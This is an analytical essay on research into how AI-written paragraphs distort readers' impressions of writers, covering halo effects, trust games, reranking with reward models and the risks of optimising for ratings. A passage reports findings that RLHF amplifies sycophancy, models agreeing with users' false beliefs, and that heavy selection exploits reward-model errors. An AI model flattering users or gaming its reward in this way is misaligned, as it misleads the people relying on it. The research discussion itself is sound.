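Real co-occurrence is the easiest to examine with existing data, because writers in Study 1 rated both their own stance and their confidence in it. If those who put themselves far from 50 were also more confident, readers who link extreme stances with confidence have learned something true about people. This evidence would be supportive but not conclusive, because self-ratings have their own response styles.

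Certainty and extremity usually go together, so an experiment could test whether readers distinguish them by using texts that separate the two. One version of a paragraph might read "I am certain that the street should close for half an hour on school mornings", and another "I suspect we should ban cars from the whole town, though I could easily be wrong." If readers rate the first writer as surer and the second as more extreme, they understand the difference, and the correlation between the ratings in ordinary texts must have another cause. If they rate the first writer higher on both, the question about extremity is measuring certainty.

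Halo is harder to define because it has several forms. Leising and colleagues describe it as the effect of a reader's attitude, since we rate people we like more favorably on every desirable attribute. Part of that attitude is specific to each reader, and having different readers rate different attributes removes that part. Leising and colleagues review a 2012 analysis of 45 samples, in which Chang and colleagues compared personality ratings from the same judge with ratings from different judges. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.16 when one acquaintance rated both traits, but at 0.04 when a different acquaintance rated each, so most of the apparent link between traits depended on having a single judge.

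Readers also share part of their attitude toward a writer, because some people are generally liked. Using separate panels does not remove this shared liking, and averaging the ratings makes it more prominent by cancelling out readers' individual quirks. Leising and colleagues warn that shared attitudes may account for much or even all of the reliability of a very reliable average. An AI text that everyone finds pleasant could therefore score higher for knowledge, clarity and friendliness, with excellent reliability on each, all because readers like its writer more.

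Better questions can reduce this kind of halo. In a study also reviewed by Leising and colleagues, Bäckström and Björklund reworded personality questions to sound less like praise or criticism, which cut the share of variance in the total score due to a single general factor from 0.53 to 0.27. Pettersson and colleagues instead had people describe themselves with sets of four words, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". The general factor grouped flattering words like "assertive" and "modest" together, even though those two are close to opposites. A study of AI text could ask whether the resident seems "sure of herself" and whether she seems "stubborn". Readers probably do find her more certain if the AI text raises both ratings, but probably like her more if it raises the first and lowers the second.

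Liking for the writer is, by itself, a poor explanation for the +0.52 correlation between ratings of extremity and clarity. Clarity is desirable, but most writers did not want to seem extreme. If readers share these preferences, liking a writer should raise their clarity ratings and lower their extremity ratings, which would make the correlation negative. A more plausible explanation is that plain, forceful sentences make a position easy to identify, so readers find the text clear and also place its writer further from the middle. Readers who can't tell what the writer thinks have little basis for answering far from 50. Röttger and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "shared perceptual structure", a description that fits shared meaning and a halo effect about equally well.

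Halo is also not always an error. If the councillor thinks the resident knows a lot about traffic because he likes her prose, then the AI text has changed how knowledgeable she seems to him. Halo does weaken the further conclusion that something in the text conveys knowledge. It is also a problem if the questionnaire creates it, because a reader who answers 29 questions in a row may make his answers consistent in a way the councillor never would. Asking some readers only one question each would show how much of the correlation between ratings comes from the questionnaire.

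### Ratings of race, income and education

A paragraph about vaccination rarely mentions the writer's income, so readers who must guess it rely on assumptions about people who write in a certain way. Some of these assumptions may be statistically sound, since years of schooling affect how people write. Others are prejudices, and readers' ratings alone are not enough to tell which are which.

The results of Study 1 support the claim that AI made writers *seem* better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English. They support only a much weaker claim about race, because that change was tiny next to the change in perceived education. With an odds ratio of 1.1, if 85% of readers took a writer to be White from her own text, about 86% would do so from the AI text. Röttger and colleagues suggest that shifts towards privileged groups could contribute to the erasure of minorities.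 Their figures make that concern more pressing for people who write English as a second language than for racial minorities in general.

To claim that AI text hides who writers are, a researcher would also need to show that readers could tell from the writers' own texts. This requires comparing readers' guesses with the writers' real backgrounds, separately for each attribute and each kind of text. If readers correctly identify 70% of non-native speakers from the writers' own texts but only 30% from their AI texts, AI has removed real information. If readers identify Black writers from their own texts no more often than they would by chance, there was no information about race to remove, and any change in the ratings comes from the AI text triggering a different stereotype.

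The distinction affects what developers should do with the ratings. A tool designed to eliminate every distortion would preserve whatever makes strangers think the resident left school early, including her spelling mistakes. A non-native speaker who used the tool to avoid condescension would get text that still prompts it. Wallach and colleagues class such effects under consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on a measurement. Researchers can avoid the worst of these effects by reporting perceived background separately, labelling it as perceived, and leaving it out of any overall faithfulness score unless the writer wants it included.

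### Whether readers act on their impressions

If ratings capture real impressions, they should predict what readers do. Study 4 tested this with money. In June 2026, 802 new readers each played four rounds of a trust game. In each round the reader had 20p and read a paragraph, then decided how much to give its author. Readers learned that the author would receive three times this amount and could return some of it. If a reader gives *x* pence and the author returns a share *s* of what arrives, the reader ends up with

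20 − x + 3 × s × x

A reader gains by giving money only if the author returns more than a third of the tripled amount. A reader who gives 10p and gets back half of the resulting 30p ends up with 25p, while one who gets nothing back ends up with 10p. The more a reader gives, the more money they risk on the author being fair.

In Study 5, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, read a paragraph, and rated their agreement again. Each reader did this for five propositions, one of which was paired with an off-topic paragraph as a control. Both studies used the same selection of text pairs from Study 1, some in which AI had changed readers' ratings very little and some in which it had changed them a great deal.

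| Advantage of AI text over own text | All pairs | Low distortion | High distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money given to the author, out of 20p | +1.56p | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Shift towards the paragraph's stance, in points | +1.41 | not significant | +2.87 |

Ratings from one set of readers predicted the behaviour of another set a year later. This is good evidence that the numbers from Study 1 are more than a by-product of filling in a form. But the figures for all pairs are averages of two extreme groups, so they may not hold for a typical AI text.

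Another trust game gave a different result. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports two online studies with 1,637 participants, some of whom could write a message to win the other player's trust, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant saved them time but had little or no effect on trust. The two findings are compatible, because people who write to seem trustworthy probably manage quite well unaided, which leaves AI less to change. In Study 4, too, the advantage was small where AI had changed little. Disclosure could also reduce the advantage. When Nakano and colleagues told readers that AI had helped with a text, perceived trustworthiness fell, and in their comments readers attributed this to a loss of sincerity and effort.

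### Whether the high-distortion pairs had weaker own texts

Röttger and colleagues infer from the difference between the two groups that the changed impressions, rather than the use of AI as such, cause the extra trust and persuasion. But they selected the pairs by how much AI had changed the ratings, and did not assign large and small changes at random. Distortion is a difference between two texts, so it can be large because the writer's own text was unusually weak.

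Suppose the AI texts are equally good in both groups and each earns its author 10p. The writers' own texts are good in the low-distortion pairs, where they earn 9.4p, and poor in the high-distortion pairs, where they earn 7.5p. The AI advantage would then be 0.6p in the first group and 2.5p in the second, almost exactly as in Study 4, and the difference between the groups would come entirely from the texts people wrote themselves.

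Study 1's results for confidence provide evidence for this possibility, since the writers who came across as least confident in their own texts gained the most from AI. Ratings also varied less for AI texts, which fits this pattern because if AI brings everyone to a similar level, those who start furthest from that level move the most. Noise in the ratings explains some of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

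The high-distortion pairs probably also include more texts in which the model supplied its own arguments, because AI changed impressions about twice as much when the model had only a rating or bullet points as when it had a full paragraph. Those arguments may have changed readers' minds regardless of who wrote them. This matters more for persuasion than for trust, because judging trust meant judging the author.

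This weakens the conclusion about the cause, but not the finding that AI texts earned more trust than the same people's own texts. Publishing the average amount given for each of the four groups of texts would show whether the own texts or the AI texts differed more between low- and high-distortion pairs. Researchers could also compare only pairs whose own texts had similar ratings. A better test would be an experiment that takes one person's own text and produces two AI versions with the same arguments, one that changes readers' impressions a little and one that changes them a lot. Different readers would see each version, and the quality of the person's own text would be the same in both comparisons.

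### Why consequences do not establish accuracy

Even a flawless version of Study 4 would not show whether readers were right to trust the writers more. An employer who believes that people with a certain accent are lazy will hire fewer of them even if he is wrong. Similarly, if an AI text makes the resident seem better educated and readers trust educated people, they will give her more money whether or not she went to university, and whether or not graduates are any fairer than other people.

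Study 4 measured how much readers gave, which does not show whether writers deserved that trust. Comparing those amounts with how much writers choose to return would test this. Each writer would say how much she would return. One group of readers would then decide how much to give her after reading her own text, and another group would decide after reading her AI text. If readers of the writers' own texts gave more to those who returned more, but readers of the AI texts gave generously to everyone, AI would have made writers look more trustworthy while making it harder to tell which of them were trustworthy.

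## Training a reward model on the ratings

Röttger and colleagues also used the ratings from Study 1 to try to reduce distortion. Study 3, which ran from December 2025 to January 2026, focused on how AI made writers seem more politically extreme, which most writers said they would not want. Its 769 new writers did the same tasks as in Study 1, except that the AI models always worked from bullet points, because extremity had risen most with that input. Then 2,543 readers rated the paragraphs on the same 29 attributes.

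The researchers compared ordinary AI paragraphs with two alternatives. For the first, they added a 113-word instruction to the prompt that told the AI model to preserve the writer's stance. For the second, called reranking, the model wrote ten candidates and the system kept the one with the smallest predicted distortion.

### Predicting how readers would see two texts

To predict distortion, a system must estimate the stance readers would see in a candidate paragraph and the stance they would see in the writer's own text. The second estimate is difficult because people who give an AI model bullet points usually haven't written a text of their own. Study 3's writers had written one for comparison, but a tool that required this wouldn't save writers any work. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to judge paragraphs and another to predict, from the bullet points, how readers would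 see the writer's own text.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data from Study 1 to make both models. The paragraph model was trained on 6,756 paragraphs, each paired with readers' rating of the writer's stance on a scale from 0 to 100. The bullet model was trained on 3,378 sets of bullet points and the corresponding ratings. On texts held out of training, the paragraph model's predictions were off by 6.15 points on average and the bullet model's by 9.28. Predicting from bullet points is harder because one person may turn "the shop might lose customers" into a passing remark and another may make it her main objection.

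Some of this error comes from noise in the ratings. With ten readers per paragraph and the invented variance components used earlier, even perfect predictions would seem to be off by 4.4 points. If the errors follow bell curves, removing that noise would leave average errors of about 4.3 points for the paragraph model and 8.2 for the bullet model.

An error of 8 points is larger than the average distortion of 7.4 points that the researchers wanted to remove. Reranking can still reduce the average distortion, because the bullet model's errors make some writers seem too extreme and others too moderate, and these errors can cancel out. A lower average is therefore weak evidence that the tool represented any particular writer more faithfully.

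### The selection rule and its blind spot

For each candidate, the system calculates

change in extremity = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |own text's predicted stance − 50|

penalty = weight × |change in extremity|

and keeps the candidate with the lowest penalty. The weight is 0.688 if the candidate seems more extreme than the writer's own text and 0.448 otherwise. Röttger and colleagues set these weights in proportion to the share of Study 1's writers who objected to each kind of change. Seeming 10 points more extreme therefore counts as much as seeming about 15 points more moderate.

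Suppose the predicted stance for a writer's own text is 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint.

| Candidate's predicted stance | Distance from 50 | Change in extremity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 35 | +15 | 10.3 |
| 74 | 24 | +4 | 2.8 |
| 62 | 12 | −8 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Among the first three candidates, the one at 74 wins. Once the candidate at 30 is added, it wins with a perfect score, even though it argues against a proposition the writer supports, because the rule compares only distances from the midpoint.

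Such a candidate will rarely appear, because the AI model works from the writer's own reasons. Someone at 70 has probably listed mostly reasons in favour, so a paragraph against the proposition would have to contradict them. Reversals are uncommon in capable models even without such reasons. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write an argument for one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and then had the same model read the argument afresh and identify the stance. Over 112 debate propositions, the stance changed sides 0.5% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 1.8% of the time with GPT-5.4. Reversals were much more common on some propositions. When GPT-5.4 had to agree that "the use of AI should be abandoned", most human annotators read all 20 of its arguments as disagreeing.

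The selection rule is more likely to go wrong near the midpoint. Suppose readers would place the resident at 56 from her own text, because she leans towards closing the road but worries about the shop and the bus. A candidate paragraph at 60 gets a penalty of 2.8. A candidate that opens with her two worries and comes out at 44 gets zero, so the tool would present her as a mild opponent of the plan. That paragraph could still be consistent with all her bullet points.

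Distance from 50 does much less harm as a measure than as a reward. Study 1 used it to describe existing texts, few of which are likely to have argued the wrong side. A reward determines which text a writer receives, so any text that scores well can be chosen, including a kind that was too rare to affect the measurements. Liu and colleagues found that trying to improve faithfulness can make texts that argue the wrong side more common. They told GPT-5.4 to check its work and revise it if the stance did not match, first in plain terms and then from the viewpoint of an impartial reviewer. Fewer moderate stances became extreme, but the share of "agree" stances that ended up on the opposite side rose from 7.6% to 25.2%. "Agree" and "disagree" are equally far from neutral, so a change from one to the other would get a perfect faithfulness score if the score were based on distance alone.

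### What reranking changed

Without any intervention, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Reranking reduced this to 3.4 points. With the extra instruction it was 6.2 points, which was not significantly different from 7.4 (p = 0.08).

The instruction may have had a small effect that the study could not confirm, but other researchers have also found that telling a model to be faithful is not enough. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to preserve the voice and meaning of people's writing on contested topics, and the models still shifted the opinions expressed in the writing. Instructions may work better with models that reason before they answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 preserved 59% of stances by default, 64% with the impartial-reviewer instruction and 78% when it also reasoned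 more. The added reasoning also removed most of the reversals. Study 3 tested the instruction only on older models.

Reranking reduced how often writers strictly preferred the AI text to their own, from 58.9% of cases without any intervention to 48.8%. This is probably because reranking also weakened effects that writers wanted.

| How the writer or text seemed | Correlation with perceived extremity | Reduction in AI's effect |
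|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.60 | 27.3% |
| Clear | 0.52 | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable | 0.28 | 16.7% |

Reranking removed more of AI's effect on attributes that were more closely related to extremity, with a correlation of 0.72 across the attributes that the researchers had not targeted. This is expected, because readers' impressions of different attributes overlap. Some of the side effects were welcome, because they weakened other distortions that writers had objected to.

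### Whether the lost preference is a cost

Röttger and colleagues see the drop in preference as a trade-off that may be hard to resolve, and they expect developers to have little incentive to build more faithful tools while it lasts. The drop is a disadvantage for a company that competes for users, and also for the writers, who had said they would like to seem clearer.

Arguably, reranking also removed polish that writers had not earned. If fluent sentences make the resident seem well informed, the councillor gives her views more weight than her knowledge justifies, which disadvantages a neighbour who writes his own letter. Readers also lose a source of information when everyone's prose is polished. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 880,000 texts and found that AI rewriting kept the core content but reduced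 the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50%. Röttger and colleagues point out that younger and more educated people in richer countries use AI more, so the advantage of polished prose may often go to people who already have other advantages.

Which argument is stronger depends on the attribute. A clearer paragraph helps both the councillor and the resident, so losing a quarter of the gain in clarity is a real drawback. Perceived knowledge is an impression of the resident rather than of the text, so losing some of that gain is a drawback only if she knows as much as the AI text suggests, which a short quiz could test. Losing some of the gain in confidence could be good or bad, since some people write more hesitantly than they feel. In any case, reranking kept nearly three-quarters of the gain in confidence and more than four-fifths of the gain in perceived knowledge, so most of any undeserved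 gain remained.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that people can be satisfied with a text and still report a loss of voice and creativity, so preference figures alone are not enough to answer the question. The writers in Study 3 explained their preferences in their own words. If those who rejected reranked text mostly complained that it was vague, the drop reflects lost clarity. If they mostly complained that it lacked force, that would suggest they preferred the distortion itself.

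Part of the drop may come from how the candidates were generated and be unrelated to faithfulness. The AI models produced them by verbalised sampling, which prompts a model for several varied answers. *Verbalized Sampling* introduced the method because trained models tend to give much the same answer each time, which would leave a reranker with little to choose between. But a model that writes ten different paragraphs at once may write each a little worse than if it wrote only one. Giving some writers a randomly chosen candidate would separate this effect from the effect of selection.

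### Why people had to judge the result

Scoring the selected paragraphs with the reward models would have cost almost nothing, but it would have made reranking look better than it was. Suppose all ten candidates for the resident would make her seem 7 points more extreme, and the paragraph model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, there is about an 82% chance that the model underestimates at least one of the ten by 5 points or more. That candidate would have a predicted distortion of 2 points or less, so it would likely be selected, and the scores would show a large improvement even though readers would find it just as extreme as the others. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), a theoretical study of this kind of selection, explains that the quality of the reward model limits how good the selected text can be, because the true reward is never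 observed.

A language model may also misread texts in a consistent direction. Liu and colleagues had nine people label the stance of 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 wrote about abandoning AI. When the intended stance was "disagree", the majority label was never "disagree strongly", but GPT-5.4 consistently chose that label. Across all 100 arguments, individual people's labels matched the majority 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4's matched it 47% of the time. The comparison slightly favours people because each person's label counted towards the majority. It also covers only one proposition. Still, a model that reads moderate text as extreme is poorly suited to judging whether a rewrite has made someone seem extreme.

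This check may be slightly weaker because 1,469 readers took part in both studies. Their Study 1 ratings helped train the reward models, so the models may fit their tastes better than other people's. Repeating the analysis with only the remaining 1,074 readers would test this.

### Designing a better reward

The blind spot is easy to remove. The system can compare the two stances directly instead of their distances from the midpoint:

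penalty = weight × |candidate's predicted stance − own text's predicted stance|

With the same weights as before, the candidates at 85, 74 and 62 keep their penalties of 10.3, 2.8 and 3.6, while the one at 30 now gets 40 × 0.448 = 17.9. For the resident at 56, the candidate at 60 still gets 2.8, but the one at 44 gets 5.4 and no longer wins. Liu and colleagues suggest rewarding a model whenever a reader recovers the intended stance from five categories. This would also catch reversals, but its strict form treats a slip from "agree" to "agree strongly" as no better than a reversal.

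Keeping the sign also shows when AI pushes everyone the same way. Suppose it moves one writer from 70 to 80 and another from 30 to 40. The first seems 10 points more extreme and the second 10 points more moderate, so the average change in extremity is zero, even though both moved 10 points towards agreement. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that one model, Gemma 3 12B, moved social media posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". In their mathematical model of a social network, such shifts can grow as people respond to one another's altered posts. Developers should therefore check the average signed change for each proposition as well as the penalty for each writer.

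A developer could use a reward that covers several attributes to find a paragraph that is clear without being more extreme, but ten candidates may not include one. If a third of candidates meet each requirement, the chance that at least one of ten meets a given requirement is 98%. With three unrelated requirements, only one candidate in 27 meets them all, and the chance that ten candidates include one falls to 31%. The developer then has to generate more candidates or relax the requirements. Each extra attribute also needs its own predictions, which bring their own errors.

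A tolerance band is one way to relax them. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that secondary qualities often need only to reach a threshold. In its example, about 90% of responses were harmless once a reward model scored them above −12 on a scale from −36 to 0. For faithfulness, the system could accept any candidate within 5 points of the predicted stance of the person's own text, then choose the clearest. Smaller differences are hard to distinguish from prediction error. But clearer texts also tend to seem more extreme, so the chosen candidates would often come from the upper half of the band. If most were near +5, the average distortion would be larger than the 3.4 points that reranking achieved. The system therefore also needs a limit on the average distortion.

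Developers could also look for better training data than ratings. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trains reward models for writing quality on experts' edits. An expert editor might well delete the resident's "I don't know", so a reward model for faithfulness would need edits from the writers themselves. But writers in Study 1 changed fewer than a quarter of the AI paragraphs, and a model trained on their edits would learn to rate almost any distortion as acceptable.

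Writers' wishes are more useful if the tool asks about them directly. The weights of 0.688 and 0.448 apply to everyone, although writers objected to different things. The resident could instead choose to allow clearer prose but no change in her stance. The tool could also show her two candidates, one closest to her predicted stance and one that reads more clearly, and predict how readers would see her after reading each. It would have to show the likely errors too, because a predicted difference of 4 points means little when the prediction for her own text is typically off by 9.

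## Whether it is safe to optimise for the ratings

In Study 3, Röttger and colleagues used readers' ratings to choose among ten candidate paragraphs and more than halved the distortion they were targeting. A developer might go further by generating a thousand candidates or by training the writing model with a reward based on the ratings. How far it is safe to go depends on the reward's flaws.

*Random noise* is the part of a score that would change with other readers, so hiring more of them reduces it.

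*Shared bias* is a mistake that readers have in common, such as taking fluent prose as a sign of knowledge, so adding more readers does not reduce it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could also cause it. If tiredness or distress affects each rater differently, averaging the ratings removes most of the effect, but if it makes most raters favour soothing text, the bias remains in the average. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data.

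A *wrong target* is a reward that accurately measures something the developer should not pursue. For example, Study 3's formula could give a perfect score to a paragraph that argued for the wrong side, and better ratings would not have prevented that.

### What selection does to a noisy score

Suppose a developer wants the clearest of ten candidates, and readers' clarity ratings have the invented variance components used earlier. The winner's score is high partly because the paragraph is clear and partly because its readers were generous. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to how clear the text really is, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separates the two:

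expected real value = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

The real gain is therefore the apparent gain times the reliability. On average, the best of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With one reader per candidate, the scores have a variance of 100 + 300 = 400 and a standard deviation of 20. The winner therefore scores 1.54 × 20 = 30.8 points above average, but the reliability is 0.25, so the real gain is 7.7 points. With ten readers, the standard deviation falls to √130 = 11.4 and the reliability rises to 0.77. The real gain rises to 13.5 points, even though the apparent gain falls to 17.5.

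Suppose only half of the variance in ratings between texts reflects how clearly the writer's position comes through, and the other half reflects general polish. Readers agree about polish, so it counts towards the ratings' reliability, and choosing the highest-rated texts favours it.

| Readers per candidate | Reliability | Apparent gain | Real gain in average impression | Part of the real gain due to polish |
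|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 30.8 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 7.7 |

Extra readers close the gap between the apparent and the real gain, but polish supplies half of the real gain in every row.

A reward for faithfulness favours the score closest to a target instead of the highest score, but the same formula applies. Suppose readers would rate the resident's confidence at 55 from her own text, and the candidates average 70. The system finds a candidate that scores exactly 55 and reports a distortion of zero. With one reader per candidate, we would expect further readers to rate that paragraph at 70 − 0.25 × 15 = 66 on average, so the real distortion is about +11. With ten readers it is about +3.5. These figures may understate the distortion, because ten paragraphs written for one person probably differ less than paragraphs by different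 people. If the candidates' variance were 40 instead of 100, the reliability with ten readers would be 40/70 = 0.57 and the distortion about +6.

When a reward model scores the candidates, the error in the scores comes from the model's predictions instead of from disagreement between readers. A developer can multiply the predicted gain by the reliability of the scores to get a more accurate forecast, but this does not change which candidate scores highest.

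### When large errors are common

With errors on a bell curve, generating more candidates always helps, if only slightly. That changes when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if heavy-tailed errors are independent of real quality, and real quality has much lighter tails, the gain in real quality shrinks to nothing as selection becomes stricter. An extremely high score then almost always comes from an extreme error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that a measure with errors of this kind can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

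An invented example shows how choosing from more candidates can raise the winning score but produce a worse paragraph. Suppose one candidate in a hundred contains a phrase that the reward model overrates so much that the candidate always wins, although such candidates are only average in clarity. Among ten candidates, at least one contains the phrase about 10% of the time, which reduces the real gain from 13.5 points to 12.2. Among a hundred candidates, at least one contains it 63% of the time, which reduces the real gain from 22 points to about 8.

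Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcome, so ratings that stop at 100 limit the damage. The two reward models they examined also seemed to have light tails. However, their more reassuring results assume that errors are unrelated to real quality, which they doubt is true in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that the result depends on how errors are linked to the goal as well as on the tails. Such a link is plausible in AI writing, because deleting "I don't know" can make a paragraph read better while making it a less faithful account of what its writer thinks.

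### What experiments on learned rewards have found

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment in 2022. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised a writing model for the smaller models' scores. The true score rose at first and later fell. When they selected the best of n candidates, it followed the formula

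true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the selected text has moved from what the writing model would normally produce. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence.) For ten candidates d is about 1.2, for 1,000 it is 2.4, and for 60,000, the most they tried, it is 3.2. The true score peaks when d reaches α/(2β), so a better reward model, with a smaller β, allows more selection before the results get worse.

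Noise that follows a bell curve cannot explain the fall, because it would leave the real gain as a fixed share of the apparent one. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to texts unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length has stopped helping. They also note that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. For perception ratings, that mismatch includes every bias that readers share, so the experiment probably understates the risk.

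Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to study how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger model. The best real gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from a thousand to a million comparisons raises the gain by about 41%, because the logarithm doubles and √2 is 1.41. The theory also implies that a developer with little data should optimise less. They have not yet tested the theory with human preferences or by training a writing model.

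Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that selecting the highest-scoring of several candidates can still produce high predicted rewards without real improvement, even when success means winning direct comparisons. They propose a variant and prove that it avoids this problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), results from ordinary selection first improved and then got worse as the number of candidates grew, while results from a more pessimistic rule kept improving.

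A bias in people's preferences can also grow during selection. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for the best of N candidates:

change in how often a trait appears = N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

The trait is 1 if a candidate has it and 0 if not, U is the share of candidates whose reward is no higher than this one's, and Cov is the covariance. Suppose 20% of the lowest-scoring paragraphs leave out the writer's doubts, 60% of the highest-scoring ones do, and the share rises evenly in between. Then 40% of all candidates leave out the doubts, but the highest-scoring of ten does so 56% of the time. This happens even if nobody rated the trait or noticed it. Shapira and colleagues studied models' habit of agreeing with users' false beliefs, and found that biased rewards changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

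### How much the labels can be trusted

These analyses assume that a label records a judgement the person really holds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption with 50 people, who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the comparisons, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected and asked for their reasons. People did not object 91% of the time, an effect known as choice blindness. In 21% of these trials, their reasons referred to the content of the rejected response, and in another 34.5% the reasons still fitted their original choice.

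The page did not show the two responses together, so some people may have forgotten which one they picked. Real labelling platforms also store the original choice. The result suggests that people aren't firmly committed to such judgements, but doesn't mean 91% of labels are wrong.

Wu also measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in part of a set of 160,800 training pairs. The reward signal, meaning the average difference between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses, halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for a small model and when 32.6% were wrong for a larger one. Accuracy on new pairs, which is the usual check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

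The halved signal matters less for reranking, which uses only the order of the scores, because halving every difference leaves that order unchanged. The drift towards length is more worrying because it suggests that a reward model relies more on easily detected features as labels become less informative. Averages over ten readers should be less noisy than single comparisons, but a reward model for an attribute that readers can hardly judge, such as income, could drift in the same way towards length or polish. When half of the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information, using the reward model to select the best of 64 responses did no better than picking at random, although the model's scores still rose with the number of candidates.

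*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many recorded preferences are not real, because people will answer a question even if they have no opinion. In one dataset, the same person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When people rated two very similar items, their ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in that dataset and in 36% in another.

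This inconsistency did not cancel out. In the second dataset, where raters judged how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But consistent raters may simply be consistently strict, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent ones produces better reward models.

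Their argument applies to some impressions of a writer more than others. A councillor has to work out where the resident stands to make sense of her comment, so when he is asked about her stance, he probably reports something he would have thought anyway. He may never wonder about her income until he has to guess it on a form. Optimising against a reward model trained on such guesses would favour an impression that hardly anyone forms unprompted. Researchers can test for this by asking the same readers again some weeks later, in different words, and can then leave out attributes on which their answers are unstable. Readers who give stable answers can still apply incompatible standards, as the psychiatrists who rated AI responses about mental health did.

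Developers can also search for the labels that do the most damage. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much each training label increases a reward model's error on a small set of trusted examples. They applied the method to a widely used dataset, and people who checked 100 of the labels it flagged judged 47 to be wrong. This figure is not the error rate of the whole dataset, because the method picks out the most suspicious labels. Which labels it flags also depends on the trusted examples. To find readers who confuse polish with knowledge, developers would need to include clumsy prose by well-informed writers in those examples.

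### What could go wrong when the reward is an impression

A system that selects text by the impression it gives readers could find cues that produce the right rating for the wrong reason. Jakesch and colleagues observed something close to this when they selected AI-written profiles that fitted people's mistaken ideas about human writing. That this could also happen with a faithfulness reward is an inference. Suppose the resident's AI text has to sound less confident to match her views. The system could add "perhaps" to the sentence about children's safety, which she is sure of, and still leave out her doubt about the bus. Readers would correctly rate her confidence at 55 but would be wrong about what she doubts.

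Another inferred risk is that optimising for the ratings could favour text that imitates stereotypes. If the resident's own text makes strangers think she left school early, a reward that includes perceived education could favour a candidate text with spelling mistakes she never makes or slang she never uses. A reward that includes perceived race could favour a caricature of how people of that race write. Study 3 targeted only political stance, so its results don't show whether this happens.

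Study 1 observed part of the danger to unusual writers. AI that was not rewarded for faithfulness made people come across as more alike, and it changed impressions most for those whose own writing was weakest. We can only infer, from how prediction works, that rewarding faithfulness would also serve unusual writers badly. A reward model trained to keep its average error small will predict something close to the average when it has little information. Suppose bullet points let it predict half of the variance in how readers would rate people's own texts. For writers whose own texts would score 20 points below average, the predicted target is then only 10 points below average. A paragraph that matches this target gets no penalty, even though it makes the writer come across 10 points too high. For a typical writer, this error is zero. Adding more readers would not reduce the error much, but giving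 the model a sample of the person's earlier writing might.

### The case for using the ratings

The main argument for using the ratings is that light selection worked when judged by people, not just by the reward model. Training without the ratings is not neutral either. Röttger and colleagues think AI distorts impressions most likely because developers already train models to produce what human raters like, and raters may like text that seems well informed, confident or upbeat. Their data fit this explanation, because the distortions that writers found more acceptable also tended to be larger (correlation 0.68). If the explanation is right, ordinary preference training already optimises impressions of the writer without anyone measuring them.

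Ratings lose some of their value as an independent check once a system optimises for them, which is a good reason to keep some ratings out of the reward. It is a weaker reason to measure readers' impressions without rewarding any of them, as a critic might propose, because an audit can reveal a distortion but not reduce it. The case for a reward is strongest for attributes like stance, which readers can judge from the text and writers do not want AI to change, and weakest for race and income.

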